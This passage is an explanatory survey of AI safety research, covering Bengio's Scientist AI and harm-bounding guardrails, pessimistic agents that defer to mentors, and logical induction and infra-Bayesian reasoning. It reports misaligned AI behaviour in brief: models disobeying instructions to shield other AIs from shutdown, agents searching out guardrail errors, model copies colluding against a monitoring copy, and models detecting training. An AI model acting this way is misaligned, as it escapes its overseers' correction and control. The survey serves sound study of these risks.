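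A computer can't calculate the posterior exactly for a large list of theories, so Bengio proposes training a neural network to approximate it. The approximation could leave out the true theory even if the prior includes it. *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* (2024) distinguishes three kinds of error. If the network has the right theories but gives them slightly wrong probabilities, further training can correct them, and the guardrail can allow a margin for the remaining error. If the network treats an implausible theory as plausible, the guardrail may block some harmless actions. If it gives almost no probability to a plausible theory, it may be confidently wrong about a catastrophe. Bengio considers missing theories the serious danger. They are also hard to find, because sampling from the network will almost never produce them.

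Bengio suggests searching beyond the theories the network samples on its own, and making sure it considers every theory that people have written down. The network would then miss only theories that people have missed too. This would be a real improvement over a network that settles on one explanation, but it would protect least against a capable agent that finds a way of causing harm no person has thought of.

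A full theory of the world would be too large to work with. Bengio and colleagues hope to derive bounds from partial theories, much as a cautious person imagines one way a plan could go wrong without modeling everything else. With this approach, no single theory might need to be entirely right. Other researchers would replace the single prior.

The other open problems are also hard. The designers must turn an ordinary-language description of harm into something the guardrail can assign probabilities to, perhaps by keeping several interpretations of the words. They must find the most cautious plausible theory quickly enough to check each action. They also need some assurance that the guardrail will not block too much. Bengio expects more computing power to bring the network's estimates closer to the true posterior, so that safety would improve as AI systems grew. But more computing power could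 also help the agent find loopholes in the guardrail's estimates, and the paper leaves open how to prevent this.

A co-author who introduced the paper by Bengio and colleagues online agreed that obtaining the Bayesian oracle is the hard part. He described the goal as "a safety case involving proofs", a more modest aim than a formal proof that the system is safe.

### Agents that defer to a mentor

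Every version of the guardrail needs some information about what counts as harm. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that can avoid catastrophes its designers never thought to define. The agent keeps just enough of its most probable models of the world to cover a fraction β (beta) of its total credence, such as 95%. It then finds each plan's lowest expected reward under any of these models and chooses the plan for which this value is highest.

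The agent can also let a mentor, such as a human, choose an action. It does this more often when the mentor seems likely to earn much more than its own cautious plan would, and it always does so when every plan is worth zero in the worst case. Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run the agent earns at least as much as the mentor, while the probability that it asks for help falls to zero.

Their main safety theorem is that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause an event that has not happened before, if a program can recognize the event within certain time and memory limits. The proof uses a false model that matches the real world exactly until the event happens, and then gives zero reward forever. No observation made before the event can count against this model, so the agent's credence in it remains a fixed fraction of its credence in the true model. If β is high enough,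 the agent keeps considering the false model, so any plan that causes the event is worth zero in the worst case. The agent must then choose another plan or ask the mentor.

The required pessimism can be extreme. The probability of failure is at most (1 − β)/(c × w), where w is the true model's prior and c is the ratio of the false model's prior to the true model's. If w is 0.01 and c is one in a million, 95% confidence of avoiding failure requires a β within half a billionth of 1. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor take every action for an initial period and using the resulting posterior as the new prior, which could make w much larger. This would also allow the guardrail to use a larger α.

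The agent avoids good new events as well as bad ones, and the theorem doesn't rule out the mentor causing a catastrophe. The agent can be run only with very simple sets of models. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) studies a related agent that has no Bayesian prior, learns only from a mentor's answers, and aims to avoid catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor does.

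Pessimism may also be useful when an AI imitates people. Developers often train language models to earn reward while penalizing them for straying too far from a base model that predicts what people would write. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this penalty can fail if the base model is an ideal Bayesian imitator. In a new situation, such an imitator can't rule out that people would do something simple but disastrous, so it gives that behavior some probability. An agent seeking reward can then adopt the behavior and receive only a small penalty. More training data reduce the problem extremely slowly, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring. When the team trained a language model this way, the agent did exploit the probability that the base model gave to simple behavior, with results they call bad but not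 catastrophic.

They propose replacing the base model with the more cautious imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. This imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the human assigns to it. If one model gives two actions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives both 0.5, the imitator takes the first with probability 0.5 and the second with probability 0.1. With the remaining probability of 0.4, it asks the human what to do. In theory this avoids the problem, but they haven't tested it because the imitator is too hard to compute.

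### Golden Handcuffs

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, get similar caution without searching for the worst model. Real rewards in their design range from 0 to 1, but the agent's prior also allows for a reward of −L, where L is large. After a long run of good rewards, the agent expects them to continue in familiar conditions. In a new situation it can't rule out −L, and since it already earns close to the maximum, it has little to gain from taking the risk.

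The agent normally follows the plan with the highest expected reward, but a fixed rule gives control to a mentor whenever the plan's value is −1 or below. If the agent has a credence of p that it will receive a reward of −L forever, the plan's value is at most 1 − (L + 1)p. With L = 999, a credence of 0.2% is therefore enough to make the agent hand over control. It also hands over control at random times, less and less often, so that it can learn from what the mentor does.

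The agent plans as if it would never hand over control, and the rule overrides it from outside the plan. Because this deference comes from the rule rather than from doubt about what people want, it continues after the agent has learned its goal.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor, or better, at almost all times. They also prove a limit on the expected number of steps for which the safety rule gives control to a mentor. That limit can be large, for example about 460,000 steps when L = 999, the discount factor is 0.99 per step and the prior on the true environment is 0.01.

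For safety, they prove that the agent will never be the first to cause an event E through its own planning if L is at least 2^(K(E) + C), where K(E) is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognizes E and C is a constant. Unlike the bound for Cohen and Hutter's agent, this one does not depend on the complexity of the environment. But each extra bit in the description of the event doubles the required L. An event that takes 100 bits to describe needs an L of at least about 10^30, before counting the constant. A larger L also makes the agent hand over control more readily.

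The paper reports no experiment, and Ebtekar and Cohen write that tests will have to show whether the agent can be safe enough and still useful. The agent isn't computable, though they hope that neural networks could approximate it. It would avoid beneficial achievements that none of its mentors could produce. The mentors must know how to act safely in whatever situation they inherit, although they don't need to recognize every dangerous action in advance. A mentor might also take over too late, after the agent has built a successor without the handcuffs.

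## The Scientist AI: a predictor meant to have no goals

A guardrail that forecasts harm is useful only if its forecasts are honest. If its model had goals of its own, it could approve a dangerous action that served them. To address this, Yoshua Bengio and twelve colleagues proposed the Scientist AI in February 2025, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. The system is built around a predictor that estimates whether statements are true and has no stake in what people do with the estimates. In June 2025, Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to build it. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, the organization started with $40 million from philanthropic backers. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, from mid-2026, gives the fullest account of the design. It sets conditions on the training and proves a bound on the chance that the training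 produces a dangerous predictor.

Bengio thinks both stages of today's training lead AI systems to pursue goals nobody gave them. In the first stage, a language model learns to predict human text, and he thinks it also picks up human drives such as self-preservation. In the second, reinforcement learning rewards answers that people approve of, which favors flattery and deception when they win approval. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, he mentioned models that disobeyed their instructions in order to protect other AIs from shutdown. He finds this behavior easy to explain as imitation of people but hard to explain as a result of reward, since it doesn't obviously benefit the model.

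### Recording claims as claims

The first change is to the training text, where a process called contextualization labels every record as one of two kinds. A factual record states something developers can verify directly, such as a measurement, a program's output or a proved theorem. Almost everything else becomes a communication act, which records that a certain source made a statement at a certain time and place. For example, the dataset would include the true statement that the Flat Earth Society's FAQ claimed in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward at 9.8 m/s², but not the claim on its own. The claim itself becomes a latent variable, meaning that nobody has observed its value and the predictor must estimate it.

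Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, use the example of a company that calls its product safe. Suppose the company would say this 95% of the time if the product were safe and 90% of the time if it were not. The likelihood ratio is only 1.06, so the statement raises a 50% credence that the product is safe to about 51%. If an independent laboratory would call the product safe 90% of the time when it is and 10% of the time when it isn't, a report from the laboratory that the product is safe would raise the same credence to 90%. The predictor has to explain why each source made its claim, and the truth of the claim is one possible explanation.

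Bengio told 80,000 Hours that engineers could label whole databases instead of judging statements one by one. Most verified facts would come from mathematics, computing and the sciences. These facts are mainly meant to teach the predictor the form of a factual statement, so that people can use the same form to ask about psychology or politics. Whenever the predictor is trained to explain a record that someone said X, the latent variables must also include "X is true". This gives the predictor practice with factual statements in fields with few verified facts.

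The predictor might still learn the wrong meaning, for example by taking "X is true" to mean "most experts would say X". The two readings fit much of the data about equally well, and the difference matters most on questions that experts get wrong. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* argues that a wrong meaning would fit the dataset less well once the predictor had to account for measurements, translations and contradictions together. The paper treats this as an assumption for experiments to test.

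### The predictor and the Explainer

A neural network learns to approximate the Bayesian posterior over all these statements, given a fixed dataset. The prior covers causal models, which are programs that specify how each variable depends on others, and favors those with short descriptions. Given a context x and a statement y, the network returns a probability, Q(y | x). The training loss must be zero when all these probabilities match the posterior and positive otherwise.

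A second component, the Explainer, proposes latent statements that might bear on a question. Suppose someone asks whether a software patch will interrupt a service, and the Explainer proposes the statement that the service depends on an outdated library. The predictor gives this statement a probability of 30%, and estimates the risk of an interruption at 80% if the statement is true and 5% if it isn't. The answer is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.275. If the network's quick answer, without the Explainer, was 5%, training penalizes the conflict between the two answers. A real system would sample several sets of latent statements and average the results. The Explainer only chooses which statements to consider, while the predictor supplies all the probabilities. People can read the statements to see what an answer was based on.

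### Training that ignores the effects of answers

An accurate predictor could still have an incentive to influence the world. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a footballer on Brazil's team who predicts that Brazil will lose at the World Cup, then throws the game to make the prediction come true. A predictor rewarded for the accuracy of its future forecasts would have the same incentive. Bengio says such a predictor might lie to people to get more computing power, or kill everyone to make the world easier to predict.

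The proposed remedy is consequence invariance, which means that developers must not reward, penalize, rank or select a predictor based on the effects of its answers, whether those effects are real, predicted or desired. They may judge it only by how well it accounts for data collected beforehand. The predictor can still forecast the effects of an answer without preferring any of them, just as a climate model can forecast a drought.

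This rule also covers decisions that developers might not think of as training. A company that kept one version of a predictor because its forecasts had pleased customers would be selecting for consequences. A later training run can include observations of what earlier answers led to, but only as ordinary records. One online critic worried that a predictor could use these records to send itself messages through its effects on the world. The paper's answer is that the current run trains on a fixed dataset, so it gives no reward for influencing the next run.

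Consequence invariance excludes many goals but not all of them, because its formal definition relies on symmetry. If swapping possible futures leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged, training must treat a predictor and its swapped version alike. In an example from the paper, a marker moves left or right along a number line, one step at a time, and the predictor's published forecast affects which way it goes. Left and right are otherwise equivalent. A consequence-invariant predictor that gives a 70% chance of a step to the right from position 3 must therefore give a 30% chance of one from position −3. It can't steer the marker to position 5 from every starting point, because that would take a push to the right from both 3 and −3. It could steer the marker to 0, because swapping left and right leaves 0 where it is.

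The exact posterior provably has this symmetry. A partly trained network almost certainly won't, because its errors will be uneven, so the requirement applies to the training process and not to every network it produces. Bengio and his co-authors acknowledge that outsiders would find the symmetry hard to check, and they leave open exactly how it relates to the plain rule against rewarding consequences.

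### Separate code that acts

The predictor only returns probabilities. A program called the scaffold selects the questions, does any planning, and controls which answers are released. Before releasing an answer, the scaffold gets the predictor's estimates of how likely a harm specified by the designers would be with and without the release. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a procedure would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that it would and a 30% chance that releasing the 55% figure would cause harm, so the scaffold withholds the figure.

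The paper measures the added risk in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). An answer that raises the chance of harm from 1% to 30% adds about 3.7. One that raises it from 50% to 60% adds only 0.4, so designers need a strict limit where the background risk is high. This guardrail relies on the predictor's overall credence in harm, while the one described earlier relies on the most cautious plausible theory.

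### The bound on dangerous predictors

Until training brings the network close to the posterior, it will make errors, and these might happen to serve a harmful goal. The theorem in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* limits the chance of this. Designers choose a harmful event H, such as the system escaping human oversight. A predictor is dangerous if deploying it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than a set limit, compared with never answering. At every step of training:

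P(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

Both terms refer to loss bands, which are groups of predictors with about the same training loss. R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band when the networks have random starting weights. C_bad is the maximum factor by which training can increase that fraction, and this limit must hold for every band and every step.

Suppose there are two bands, and one in a billion random networks is dangerous in the first and one in 100 million in the second. R_shell is then 10^−8. If training makes these fractions at most 1,000 times larger, the chance of a dangerous predictor is at most 10^−5, or one in 100,000. The proof multiplies in this way within each band, then averages over the bands. If training could make the fractions 100 million times larger, the bound would be 1 and therefore useless.

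The argument for a small R_shell is that serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In the paper's example, the predictor guards a mental-health chatbot that could gradually harm its users. Suppose the harm requires the predictor to misjudge 100 messages to each of 100 users, and 1% of the predictors in a band would make any given error. If the errors were independent, the fraction making all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. The paper gives this figure only for scale, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. In practice the errors would be far from independent, because one network makes all the judgments. If one predictor in a million had a flaw that made it overlook slow manipulation, R_shell could be as high as one in a million.

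An appendix gives a geometric version of the argument. Suppose a predictor's errors are equally likely to point in any direction in a space of 10,000 dimensions, and that 100 of them matter for H. On average, those 100 dimensions contain 1% of the squared error, and by the paper's formula, the chance that they contain 5% or more is below 10^−89. But this estimate can fail badly if the training loss hardly changes in the harmful directions, because large errors would then be common there.

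The argument depends most on the size of C_bad. The theorem assumes that a finite C_bad exists, but one nearly always does, so the bound is useful only if C_bad is much smaller than 1/R_shell. The argument for a small C_bad is that consequence invariance removes any signal that would lead training towards dangerous predictors. But training can still favor them by accident. Suppose networks that can plan also predict better, so that training makes nearly every network in a band a planner, and one planner in a thousand is dangerous. The dangerous fraction would then be about one in a thousand, however small it was among random networks. If it was 10^−20,000 among random networks, C_bad would have to be at least 10^19,997.

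The paper acknowledges that features that help training could happen to correlate with danger, and argues that the effect should be small compared with how rare dangerous predictors are. It measures neither quantity. LawZero nonetheless writes that this training "does not produce a schemer", which goes well beyond the theorem. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) more carefully describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions.

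### What the paper leaves open

Bengio and his co-authors list many things that they have not shown:

- They specify what contextualization must achieve but give no finished algorithm for it.
- They have not established that R_shell is small for any particular harm, and they can't directly compute R_shell or C_bad.
- Their accuracy results describe what happens with enough data and computing power, and don't say how much is enough.
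- They do not settle whether the data contain enough information to recognize the relevant dangers.
- The theorem doesn't cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes that aren't coordinated, hostile queries, agents built on the predictor, or several predictors that interact.
- Designers must choose the harmful event themselves.

They also assume that the guardrail would be adequate if the predictor matched the posterior exactly. But limiting the risk from each answer doesn't necessarily make the guardrail adequate, because many small risks can add up, as they did for the exploding slot machine.

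The theorem also measures danger by the posterior, not by what would really happen, so a predictor counts as safe if it misses a hazard that the posterior also misses. This matters because the prior favors short descriptions, as the universal prior does, and Christiano's argument about manipulated predictions might therefore apply to it too. The paper replies that a posterior can include models of malicious agents without being a malicious agent itself, and that it would then predict the harm they do. That answer works for a model that openly predicts harm, but the simulators in Christiano's argument would supply a false forecast in which no harm occurs, making the guardrail less cautious.

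### Can a predictor do science without acting?

Critics on online forums doubt that prediction can be separated from agency. One argues that a predictor can't identify causes from passive observation without experiments or assumptions about causes, so a predictor that never acts would fall behind AI systems that explore. Another commenter replies that such assumptions are easy to find, since causes come before their effects and people usually describe causes correctly.

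Bengio responds by separating predicting from choosing experiments. A good predictor can estimate how much an experiment would reduce its uncertainty. The scaffold can then propose the most informative experiment, and the guardrail can check it for harm. The predictor can also learn from records of what people and other AI systems did and what happened next. This is a plausible way to get causal knowledge without training the predictor on the results of its own actions. But the complete system does act, so its safety depends on the scaffold, which the theorem doesn't cover.

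### Predictions that change what they predict

A critic of the 2025 proposal objected that a predictor would make worse forecasts if it ignored its own influence. The 2026 version accounts for that influence by treating the release of an answer as an intervention and estimating what would happen if the scaffold released a given figure. The scaffold then looks for a figure that would still be correct after its release.

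Sometimes several different forecasts would each be accurate if published. Suppose that a published forecast of 50% or more would make depositors empty a bank, giving it a 90% chance of failure, and that any lower forecast would leave the chance at 10%. Forecasts of 90% and 10% would both be accurate, and a predictor with goals could choose whichever served its goals. In the Scientist AI, the scaffold chooses by a written rule that people can inspect, such as preferring the forecast with less predicted harm, so the designers decide how the system influences the world.

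In other cases, no forecast would be correct once released. Suppose that a forecast of 50% or more would make people take precautions that cut the risk of an epidemic to 10%, while a lower forecast would leave it at 80%. The paper allows the scaffold to release roughly the forecast closest to the risk that would result from releasing it. Here that is just under 50%, although the risk would then be 80%. It would be more useful to tell people both risks and what each depends on.

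### Hidden goals and unspoken knowledge

One objection is that training might produce a network that contains its own optimizer, a process that searches for ways to reach a goal. Bengio and his co-authors reply that such a process would have to make many coordinated errors on safety questions, which the training loss penalizes and their theorem covers. The predictor also has no memory between queries, so it can't easily carry out a plan over many answers. But the reply still depends on C_bad being small, because the objection is that training might favor such networks for their accuracy.

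A related problem is that a network may contain knowledge that its answers leave out. Researchers call the task of extracting it "eliciting latent knowledge." The Scientist AI states its latent variables in ordinary language, so people can ask about them directly, and training penalizes explanations that don't support their conclusions. Bengio says this solves only part of the problem, since the network could also encode beliefs that never appear in words. The paper argues that its bound also applies to those beliefs if they lead to coordinated errors. The bound would not cover an isolated failure to report a danger.

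### When the posterior is too hard to compute

Since the network only approximates the posterior, it might give a confident answer where the posterior is uncertain. The paper proves that the share of such cases among the questions people actually ask goes to zero as training continues. But the proof assumes that the network converges to the posterior on nearly all of those questions, and the result follows almost directly from that assumption. Until the network gets that close, the paper recommends wide safety margins and withholding answers when the uncertainty is large.

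A low error rate is acceptable when questions arise by chance, but an agent that searches for errors is much more likely to find them. If the guardrail wrongly passes one harmful action in 10,000, an agent that tries a million harmful actions will find about 100 that pass. Bengio acknowledges that a determined adversary could always get past an imperfect guardrail.

### Turning the predictor into an agent

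A user could easily turn an honest predictor into an agent by asking how likely each possible action is to achieve some goal, then taking the action with the highest probability. Critics see this as a reason to doubt that the proposal helps. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that he intends to build agents in roughly this way while keeping the safety guarantees. One network would both choose actions and estimate their harm, and developers would train it to avoid actions whose risk it can't estimate reliably. This should help prevent an agent from exploiting the guardrail's errors, as long as the network can detect when its estimates are likely to be wrong.

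The Scientist AI design wouldn't stop a person from removing the guardrail or telling the AI to fend for itself. Bengio says that technical safety isn't enough, and that countries will need agreements on how they develop AI and who controls it.

### Experiments so far

No experiment has yet tested the Scientist AI at scale. In his 2026 interview, Bengio said LawZero planned to train small models from scratch, with fewer than about 10 billion parameters, and compare their honesty and ability with those of ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. It also planned to continue training larger existing models with the new objective and contextualized data. This second approach is much cheaper but lacks the mathematical guarantee, which requires training from scratch. Bengio estimated that training a full-scale model from scratch would cost billions of dollars.

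In early runs, most of the open-weight models the team tried scored lower on standard benchmarks after a little extra training on any data. Bengio suspects that their developers had fitted them too closely to those tests, which makes it hard to tell whether the new training reduces their real ability. He reported no results on honesty.

The one experiment on LawZero's *Research* page tests ordinary language models, not a model trained as a Scientist AI. Models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could detect when researchers had disturbed their internal activity and often identify which sentence was affected. LawZero suggests that models might use such signals to recognize that they are being trained.

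*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* also proposes ways to test the theorem's assumptions. Researchers could search for dangerous predictors within narrow ranges of loss. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but finding few would not confirm it, because a search can miss them. Researchers could also compare predictors with the same loss and check whether anything that affects training, such as gradient size, helps identify the dangerous ones. If something did, C_bad could be large.

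## Reasoners whose hypotheses leave out the real world

The harm bound for a cautious guardrail requires the true theory to be among those the guardrail considers. An AI that is part of the world, which researchers call an embedded agent, is unlikely to meet that condition. The theorem about the Scientist AI measures accuracy against the posterior, which is a less useful standard if every hypothesis behind it is false. Researchers have tried to identify what goes wrong when an embedded agent reasons as a Bayesian, and have proposed two replacements for ordinary Bayesian theory.

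### Too big for its own hypotheses

The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy argued on the AI safety podcast AXRP (2021) that an agent is "too big to fit into its own hypothesis space", because it has to work with all its hypotheses and so each must take less computation than the agent does. An exact self-prediction could also make itself false, since an agent that hears what it is about to do may do the opposite. The agent's hypotheses can't describe the rest of the world exactly either. Appel and Kosoy (2025) note in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that any list of theories containing an exact description of physical law would be too large to use.

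Solomonoff's predictor avoids the problem because it is outside the world it predicts. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, asked what would replace it for an agent inside the world. Such an agent should consider only worlds that contain it, but nobody had worked out which worlds those are or how to weight them.

Wyeth and Hutter compare AIXI, the agent built on Solomonoff's predictor, to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but is not in the game. They also study joint AIXI, which brings the agent into the picture by using the universal prior to predict its own actions as well as its observations. They prove that the predictor can fail to fully learn even a very simple world, where the agent chooses 0 or 1 and receives its choice as the reward. For some sequences of actions, the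 probability it assigns to the correct reward keeps falling short of 1, and the probability it assigns to the whole run of correct rewards shrinks to zero.

This failure can happen because each hypothesis now has to predict both the actions and the rewards. A hypothesis with the right rule for rewards can lose its weight to one that gets some rewards wrong but predicts the actions better.

This result is less damaging than it may look. Wyeth and Hutter assume that an adversary picks the actions, and joint AIXI might never choose those actions itself. The universal prior also assigns some probability to the data stopping. If the predictor rescales its probabilities so that they add up to 1, it eventually learns any deterministic world, even against an adversary. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this extends to worlds involving chance, but leave the question open.

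### Agents that predict one another

A second agent makes realizability even harder to achieve. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes two players who each keep a list of strategies the other might use. Each player works out the best strategy given its credences, but this strategy may not be on the other player's list. Adding player 1's strategy to player 2's list changes what player 2 expects, so player 2's best strategy may become one that is missing from player 1's list. Adding that strategy to player 1's list can cause the same problem again. To avoid this, the players need lists that already include the best strategies of players who use those lists.

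An earlier solution relies on a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the oracle. When any definite answer would make itself false, the oracle answers at random. Wyeth and Hutter favor this approach, partly because a program with unlimited time can approximate such an oracle ever more closely. They add that the resulting agent has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how it would reason about improving itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* offers an alternative, proving that there is a predictor that covers every computable world and worlds containing agents that use the same predictor.

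Agents of this kind predict their own actions, so they can treat their own choices as evidence about what similar agents will choose. Suppose two copies of an AI play a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Defecting scores higher whatever the other copy does, so it is the rational choice in classical game theory. But if an agent expects the other to match its choice with probability q, it values cooperating at 3q and defecting at q + 5(1 − q), so it should cooperate if q is above 5/7, or about 71%.

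The paper also proves that a prior favoring short programs always makes an agent's own behavior at least slightly informative about its environment, because a world whose agents share code has a shorter description than one whose agents are unrelated. Cooperation between AI systems on this basis could prevent harmful conflicts. But it could also lead copies of a model to cooperate against a developer who uses one to monitor another, since a model that would overlook a copy's violation has reason to expect the copy to do the same for it.

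These constructions restore realizability only for ideal reasoners that no computer can run. A real system would still have to leave most of the world out of its hypotheses.

### Knowing the program but not its output

Ordinary probability theory also assumes logical omniscience, which means knowing every logical consequence of every hypothesis. No real reasoner can do this. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate the problem with a box that contains an elaborate chain of levers and ramps. A ball goes in at the top and comes out of one of two chutes. A Bayesian may be unsure which machine is in the box, but a Bayesian who knows the machine exactly must also know where the ball will come out, however long the calculation would take.

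The assumption follows from the rule that a claim can't be more probable than anything it implies. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) applies this rule to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, then in standard logic every statement implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2, so a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. If the claim is false, the Bayesian must give it a credence of zero. Neither case allows a credence of 10%, which is the sensible one for somebody who hasn't calculated the digit.

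Betting arguments for the probability axioms have this problem too. If the digit is a 7, a person who has only 10% credence that it is will accept 10 cents for a ticket that is certain to pay a dollar. A bookmaker can guarantee the person's loss just by knowing a fact of arithmetic that the person doesn't. An AI is nearly always in the same position as that person when it predicts what a piece of software will do or what follows from a complicated plan.

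### Logical induction: credences as market prices

Garrabrant and colleagues weaken the betting argument's requirement so that a reasoner with limited computing power can meet it. They imagine a market with a share for every sentence in a mathematical language. A share is worth $1 if its sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Every day the reasoner sets a price for each share and must buy or sell at that price. A price of 75 cents represents a credence of 75%. A theorem prover slowly adds to a public list of proved sentences.

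Each trader is a computer program. On day n, it submits orders that depend on the prices so far, and the time it takes to prepare them can grow no faster than some fixed power of n. Its holdings have a value under each assignment of truth and falsehood that the proofs so far have not ruled out. A trader exploits the market if these values never fall below some fixed loss but rise without limit over time. A logical inductor is a reasoner whose prices no such trader can exploit.

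A reasoner that priced "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever would fail the test. A trader could buy one share a day, risk only what it spent before the proof appeared, and gain 50 cents every day after that.

To pass the test, the reasoner must also learn patterns before it can prove them. In an example from the paper, a program takes a number n and always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no proof covers every n at once. Running the program confirms any single case, though this takes far longer as n grows. Let claim n be the statement that the program outputs 0, 1 or 2 when given n.

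Suppose the price of claim n on day n kept dropping below 90 cents. A trader could buy one share, wait for the theorem prover to confirm the claim, collect the dollar and repeat. It would never have more than $1 at stake and would gain at least 10 cents each time, so its total profit would grow without limit. A logical inductor rules this out, so its price for claim n on day n must approach $1. Even if the theorem prover took until day 10^n to confirm claim n, the inductor would be almost certain of the claim on day n, for large enough n.

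Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer can produce such prices. Their algorithm lists all the traders, gives them budgets, and combines them into one firm, giving less weight to traders later on the list. On day n it searches for prices at which the firm can gain at most 2^−n dollars, however the open questions turn out. The firm's total gain therefore stays below $1. If any trader could make unlimited profits, the firm would too, so no trader can make unlimited profits.

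For such prices to exist, orders must change smoothly as prices change. A sentence could, for example, be true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. If a trader bought it at any price below 50 cents and sold it at any other, no price would be stable. If the trader's orders instead shift smoothly from buying to selling as the price rises, at some price it does neither. This allows a logical inductor to hold sensible credences about its own credences, which an AI reasoning about itself would need.

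In the long run the prices obey the probability axioms. If no fast method predicts the digits of π, the inductor also learns to assign 10% credence to a distant digit being a 7. But Garrabrant and colleagues concede that the algorithm has an "abysmal runtime". They also prove that there is no computable formula for how long the price of a provable sentence will take to get close to $1. With such a formula, one could determine whether any given sentence is provable by waiting that long and checking its price, but no algorithm can determine this for every sentence.

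A safety argument about a particular decision can't rest on the logical induction criterion. If someone replaced a logical inductor's prices for the first billion days with nonsense, it would still be a logical inductor, because a trader can make only a limited profit in a limited time. Solomonoff's bound at least caps the total error. The algorithm also can't concentrate on the question that matters, such as whether a given program is safe to run. The theory does provide a coherent account of good credences about programs that nobody has time to run, which designers could use as a target for practical approximations. Garrabrant and colleagues leave it to experiment whether a version with a small set of fast traders would work well.

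### Ellsberg's urn

Logical induction still settles on a single probability for each claim. The other replacement allows a reasoner to have no single probability where the evidence doesn't support one. The best-known case for doing so comes from the economist Daniel Ellsberg, who in 1961 described an urn containing 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Somebody draws one ball, and four bets are on offer:

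| Bet: $100 if the ball is | Expected value if all 60 are black | Expected value if all 60 are yellow | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $33.33 | $33.33 | $33.33 |
| Black | $66.67 | $0 | $0 |
| Red or yellow | $33.33 | $100 | $33.33 |
| Black or yellow | $66.67 | $66.67 | $66.67 |

Many people prefer the bet on red to the bet on black, and also prefer "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". No single prior yields both choices. The first requires red to be more probable than black. The second requires "black or yellow" to be more probable than "red or yellow", and since yellow is in both bets, black must be more probable than red. Changing the utility function doesn't reconcile the choices, because every bet pays either $100 or nothing.

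Someone who considers every possible mix of black and yellow and judges each bet by its lowest expected value across those mixes makes the common choices. In both cases they pick the bet whose chances they know.

### Infra-Bayesianism: sets of distributions

Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who writes online as Diffractor, turned this kind of reasoning into a theory of learning agents in 2020, in their *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. A hypothesis in infra-Bayesianism is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. The set Ψ (psi) gives a quantity f the expected value

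E_Ψ[f] = min over μ in Ψ of E_μ[f]

and the agent chooses the plan for which this worst-case value is highest.

A hypothesis made of a set of probability distributions can state a partial truth about the world. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) gives the example of a predictor that has to label a series of inputs without predicting the inputs. The rule for the labels is compatible with a family of distributions and gives no prior over them. Kosoy proved that a forecaster can learn partial rules like this from data, under certain conditions. Appel and Kosoy describe a household robot that can predict its own movements and those of objects fairly well, but can predict only that people's behavior will fall within some range. Such a hypothesis can be true even though nobody has a full theory of people.

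The agent assumes the worst case only within each set. It still has a prior over its hypotheses and averages across them in the ordinary way. If it has learned a hypothesis that limits the chance of a meteor strike to one in a billion, it can plan on that basis.

Learning from evidence needs more care here than in Bayesian theory. Suppose the urn's owner will pay $100 for a yellow ball in any case, and the agent will choose between red and black only after hearing that the ball isn't yellow. Beforehand, the best plan is to choose black, because that is equivalent to betting on "black or yellow", which has a worst-case value of $66.67. But if the agent then conditionalizes each distribution separately and ignores the yellow case, the worst-case value is $33.33 for red and $0 for black, so it would abandon its plan and choose red.

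Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, explain how infra-Bayesian updating avoids this reversal. The agent attaches an extra number to each distribution for the value it expected from the possibilities the evidence has ruled out. If all 60 balls are yellow, black is now worth nothing, but the agent adds the $66.67 it expected from yellow. If all 60 are black, black is worth $66.67 and the agent adds nothing. The worst case for black is therefore still $66.67, compared with $33.33 for red, so the agent keeps to its plan. When every set of distributions has just one member, the rule gives the same results as conditionalization.

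### What the regret bounds guarantee

Appel and Kosoy measure an agent's performance by its regret, the amount by which its total reward falls short of a benchmark. Their benchmark is the best average reward that a true hypothesis guarantees in the worst case. If several hypotheses are true, a good agent eventually does at least about as well as the most favorable one guarantees. In each round, nature may choose any distribution within the set, and its choice may depend on the agent's earlier actions.

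For tasks that repeat in episodes and have a limited number of states, they prove that regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes. Under this bound, halving the average regret per episode takes about four times as many episodes, compared with about eight times as many under the best earlier bound. Their algorithm isn't computationally efficient, and *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) studies computation in a related setting.

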